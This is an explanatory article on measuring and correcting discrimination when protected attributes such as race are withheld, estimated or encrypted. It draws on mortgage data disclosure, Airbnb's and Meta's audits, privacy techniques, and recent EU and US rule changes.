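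None of this requires knowing everyone's group. With a random sample of 1,000 people from each group, the lender could estimate its 30-point gap with a standard error of about two points. A company that can't justify recording every customer's race might still justify asking a few thousand, though it couldn't then set a separate cut-off for each group because it wouldn't know most customers' race.

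### What stored labels expose

Thieves can steal a stored label, and staff can misuse it. HKS Spotlight, a collection of case studies, lists outsiders with bad intentions and insiders who do harm by accident as risks of studying race at Airbnb. Insiders can also do harm on purpose. Hamman and colleagues describe an advertiser who shows an expensive home only to rich White people and poor Black people. No rich Black person sees the advertisement, but if the four combinations of race and income are equally common, both races see it equally often and the selection-rate gap is 0.

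Governments can demand labels as well. In 1943 the US Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, DC, after a wartime law suspended the usual confidentiality. A new law can therefore override a promise to use a column only for audits.

People may also refuse to answer, and the refusals can distort the audit. Suppose 100 of the 300 rejected applicants from group G had left the question blank. G's approval rate would appear to be 200 out of 400, or 50%, and the measured gap would shrink from 30 points to 20.

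Storing a sensitive attribute adds less risk when outsiders can already infer it. A thief who has US customers' names and addresses can estimate race fairly well, so a race column adds some precision, mostly for the people whose race the estimate gets wrong. Disability and sexual orientation are much harder to infer from names and addresses, so a column recording either would add much more risk, and the case for keeping it is weaker.

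### Race without credit scores

Public US mortgage data includes applicants' race but leaves out their credit scores, which are among lenders' main reasons for refusing loans. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires lenders to report their mortgage lending. Congress added race, sex and income to the required data in 1989, and since 1991 the government has published a file with one row per application. After the financial crisis, Congress also required lenders to report credit scores and told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to protect applicants' privacy.

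Under the CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019), the regulator alters a column if publishing it would create a privacy risk that the public benefit doesn't justify.

| Column | Public version |
|---|---|
| Race, sex | Published by category |
| Age | Ten-year bands between 25 and 74, with a marker for 62 and over |
| Loan amount, property value | Midpoint of a $10,000 interval |
| Monthly debt as a share of income | Exact from 36% to just under 50%, in bands elsewhere |
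| Credit score, address, dates, result of automated underwriting | Withheld |

The CFPB kept exact debt ratios in the range where many lenders set their cut-offs, so that users can see which side of a cut-off an applicant falls on. The $10,000 intervals for loan amounts give borrowers with small loans more privacy but less accurate data, because the maximum error of $5,000 is 20% of a $25,000 loan and 1% of a $500,000 loan.

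Credit scores aren't public, so they don't help anyone identify a borrower. The CFPB withheld them because an outsider who identified a borrower another way, such as by matching the loan to property records, would then learn the score. A few lenders' representatives supported the decision, but one argued that re-identification would be extremely difficult and that scores were critical for finding discrimination. Consumer groups proposed publishing percentile ranges instead, but the CFPB replied that a borrower's rank would be about as sensitive as the score itself.

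Without the scores, an outsider can't tell unequal treatment from unequal credit records. In this invented example, a lender treats both races identically.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a high credit score | 70% | 40% |
| Refusal rate, high score | 5% | 5% |
| Refusal rate, low score | 25% | 25% |
| Refusal rate overall | 11% | 17% |

Martinez and Kirchner (2021), in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, analysed 2.4 million applications from 2019 for the news site The Markup. They compared applicants with similar incomes, debts, loans and neighbourhoods, using 17 variables in all. They reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to refuse Black applicants as White ones, 1.7 times for Native American, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander and 1.4 for Latino applicants. These figures appear to be odds ratios, which overstate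 the differences in refusal rates. If a lender refuses 10% of White applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 means it refuses 16.7% of comparable Black applicants, rather than 18%.

Four trade bodies objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories. One lender, Fairway, said its own analysis included credit characteristics and found no significant racial gap. The objection has merit, since the median score of White applicants for the most comparable loans was 35 points higher than that of Black applicants. But outsiders could not answer it without access to the scores. According to Inman's *Deep dive into mortgage data claims glaring racial disparities* (2021), The Markup's journalists attributed the missing scores partly to the industry's lobbying.

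Economists at the Federal Reserve could use the confidential file. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found that lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. After they accounted for credit scores, debts and the recommendations of automated systems that don't use race, the unexplained gap was two percentage points for Black applicants and about one for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Earlier studies had found unexplained gaps of 7 to 10 points, but they lacked other important factors as well as credit scores, so the scores alone may not explain why those gaps were larger. An economist at the FDIC, a bank regulator, found remaining gaps of two to three points, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*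 (2022).

Bhutta and colleagues suspect that even their small gap overstates unequal treatment. The automated systems, which ignore race, also recommended fewer approvals for minority applicants with the same recorded risk, so the file must lack something relevant, such as savings. In addition, the lenders that were most lenient towards White applicants had unexplained gaps close to zero. Cornerstone Research's *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025) goes further, arguing that neither version of the file contains all the important factors, such as past bankruptcies. The warning is fair, but a missing factor biases the estimated gap only if it still differs between the races after accounting for the recorded factors.

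The lenders were therefore largely right that the public file exaggerates unequal treatment. But the confidential results don't show that the whole system is fair. The analysis counts a low credit score as a legitimate reason for refusal, even where the score reflects earlier discrimination, and Bhutta and colleagues also found that minority borrowers received worse service. The case shows that restricted records can settle a dispute that public data can't, provided someone independent can use them, though a journalist still can't repeat the analysis.

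### Perceived race at Airbnb and estimated race at Meta

Airbnb doesn't ask its users about race. Its Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, measures the booking success rate, the share of US guests whose reservation goes through after they click "Reserve". The company groups guests by the race that others would perceive from their first name and profile photo. Perceived race suits this purpose better than self-reported race because it is what a discriminating host would act on.

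Airbnb's engineers described the procedure in a 2020 technical paper. An outside partner receives names and photos without account details and returns a perceived race for each. Airbnb joins these labels to booking records that it has already made k-anonymous, and alters some labels so that no group of matching records contains only one race. Analysts can then compare racial groups without looking up the race of a particular user.

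Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports success rates for a sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021. The rate was 91.4% for Black guests, 93.4% for Latino and Asian guests and 94.1% for White guests. Requests from Black guests therefore failed about 46% more often than those from White guests. According to *Airbnb's Quest to Tackle Racial Discrimination* (2024), the trade body VRMA's summary of a Bloomberg report, by late 2024 the gap between Black and White guests had halved and the rate for Black guests was almost 95%.

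Airbnb (2024) credits the improvement partly to its own changes, which include showing hosts the guest's photo at a different stage. Airbnb had no comparison group, so its figures can't show how much those changes contributed. The measure also excludes people who never click "Reserve" because they expect a refusal.

The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's software delivered housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a system that measures differences in who sees these advertisements and corrects them automatically. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares the demographic make-up of those viewers with that of everyone eligible to see it. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds differentially private noise to the totals. If the two groups differ too much, the system changes how strongly the advertisement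 competes to be shown to particular viewers. The settlement required Meta to reduce the difference for estimated race to 10% or less for 81% of the larger housing campaigns by the end of 2023.

Noise of this kind has little effect on measurements of an audience of thousands. The Commerce Department's 2026 ban on noise in official statistics doesn't apply to companies. The choice of measure matters more than the noise, because a system that checks only race and sex would approve an advertiser who reaches rich White people and poor Black people.

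### Computing on encrypted labels

People have to trust both Airbnb and Meta with the labels these companies hold. In 2018, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed that people give a company their attribute only in encrypted form, with a regulator holding the other part of the secret.

The simplest version splits each applicant's label into two shares. The label is 1 for members of group G and 0 for everyone else. Ann belongs to G, so her label is 1. Her phone picks a random number below 1,000, say 370, and sends it to the regulator, then sends 631 to the company. The two shares add up to 1,001, and the system keeps only the last three digits, 001. Neither share alone reveals her group. To audit the lender's 550 approvals, the company and the regulator each add up their shares for those applicants. The last three digits of the combined total are 200, which is the number of approved applicants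 from G, and neither side has seen any applicant's label. More elaborate versions can train a fair model in the same way.

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* calls this approach hard to achieve because all users have to be online at once. That problem doesn't arise when people hand over their shares in advance. Cost is a more serious obstacle. Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos (2024), in *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, point out that large technology companies are among the few that can afford such tools, and ask whether privacy technology could hinder investigations of bias. The scheme also fails if the company and the regulator pool their shares, and it doesn't protect people from what the answers reveal.

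### What repeated questions reveal

Many lenders separate model developers from a compliance team that holds the protected attributes. The developers may ask the team how large the gap between groups is. Hamman and colleagues showed that the answers can reveal the attributes.

A developer who wants to know Ann's group could submit a model that approves only her. The sign of the selection-rate gap then reveals her group. A compliance team would probably notice such a model, but two ordinary ones work as well. Suppose the team reports that a model's approval rate is 30 percentage points higher for H than for G, with 500 people in each group. The developer then submits a second model that differs only in refusing Ann, whom the first approved. If the gap rises to 30.2 points, Ann belongs to G, and if it falls to 29.8, she belongs to H.

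Each answer gives the developer an equation, and with enough equations the developer can solve for everyone's attribute. For 1,000 people, 999 well-chosen questions are enough. If one group is small, far fewer are needed, because most of the unknowns have the same value. The number needed grows with N log(n/N), where n is the number of people and N is the size of the smaller group. For ten people among 1,000, this is about 46, multiplied by a constant.

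The remedy is to add noise to the answers. One person's label barely changes the gap between two groups of 500, but in a group of two it can change the gap by 50 percentage points. Ordinary Laplace noise is scaled to the worst possible file, so it can be large enough to obscure the answer. Hamman and colleagues instead scale the noise to the actual file, while limiting what the amount of noise reveals, and report more accurate answers at the same level of privacy. The compliance team must still limit the number of questions, because the privacy losses from each answer add up.

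### Correcting bias with guessed labels

An organisation that holds no labels can estimate them, but errors in the estimates carry over into the audit. If an auditor assigns everyone in the lender's district 1 to G and everyone in district 2 to H, the measured approval rates are 46% for G and 64% for H, a gap of 18 points, while the true gap is 30. Errors can also exaggerate bias. If the officers had ignored the group and approved 40% of applicants in district 1 and 70% in district 2, the true gap would be 18 points and the auditor would measure 30.

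Correcting the gap runs into the same problem. Suppose the lender closes the measured gap in its original file by approving 90 more of the 270 people it refused in district 1, chosen at random. About 80 of them belong to G and 10 to H. Both districts now have an approval rate of 64%, so the auditor sees no gap. But the lender approves 56% of G and 72% of H, and more than half of the original gap remains.

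This is still an improvement, which agrees with the main finding of *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*. The paper tested six correction methods on three datasets while varying the accuracy of the race or gender labels. With reasonably accurate labels, the corrected models were fairer than the best uncorrected one and about as accurate. Wrong labels had the least effect on a method that shifts the values in each column until the groups' distributions match.

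Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether labels are good enough. The same article describes an earlier experiment in which several predictors were all between 82% and 85% accurate, yet differences in whom they misclassified affected the measured fairness. An auditor should check the estimates against a sample of true labels, and so still has to collect some.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They don't include sex or age, so a company can audit its treatment of women under the ordinary rules.

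Estimating the attribute doesn't avoid the prohibition. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests, including a partner's name, online. The court held that information from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation falls into the special categories. A European bank that guessed customers' ethnicity from their surnames would probably need an exception, just as it would if it asked them.

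Article 10(5) of the AI Act created such an exception for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and put a broader Article 4a in its place. It took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers of other AI systems and models may now use special-category data to find and correct bias, and so may organisations that merely deploy a system, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must meet all of these conditions:

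- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
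- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter test, according to the National Law Review (2026). Legislators restored it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

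The condition on synthetic data should be easiest to meet for small groups, because synthetic data often distort their records most. Two other conditions could hinder good auditing. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would rule out an outside partner like Airbnb's, and perhaps an independent auditor. Deleting the labels after a correction makes it harder to check a year later whether the bias has come back. The article also expressly creates no obligation for the newly included organisations to look for bias, so most organisations are permitted but not required to do so.

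A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the proposal includes a legal ground for sensitive data that a developer can't feasibly remove from an AI system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that it was still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026.

### US lending rules

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders, however, must ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor them, and any lender may ask as part of a test of its own compliance. Because of the general ban, lenders and regulators tend to rely on estimates of these characteristics for car loans and credit cards. In a 2013 case against the car lender Ally, for example, the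 CFPB used estimates based on surnames and addresses to identify discrimination.

The government has since narrowed what such an audit can prove. Under the "effects test", a lender could break the law with a neutral rule, such as "refuse district 1", that harmed one group much more than others, unless it had a good business reason. In April 2025 an executive order made these disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies. A year later the CFPB removed the test from Regulation B and declared that the Act doesn't recognise this kind of liability, according to its page on 12 CFR Part 1002. The CFPB says this brings the rules into line with the statute. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the change severely weakens fair-lending enforcement.

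The change took effect on 21 July 2026 after about 64,500 public comments, most of which opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

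Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but under its current rule the CFPB now gives less weight to statistics on a neutral policy's effects. A lender that audits itself may find a gap that the regulator no longer pursues. It also has fewer ways to act on the finding, because the same rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

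In May 2026 the CFPB also cut back the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. It dropped prices, reasons for refusal and the detailed racial and ethnic categories. Outside analysts will still be able to compare broad racial groups.
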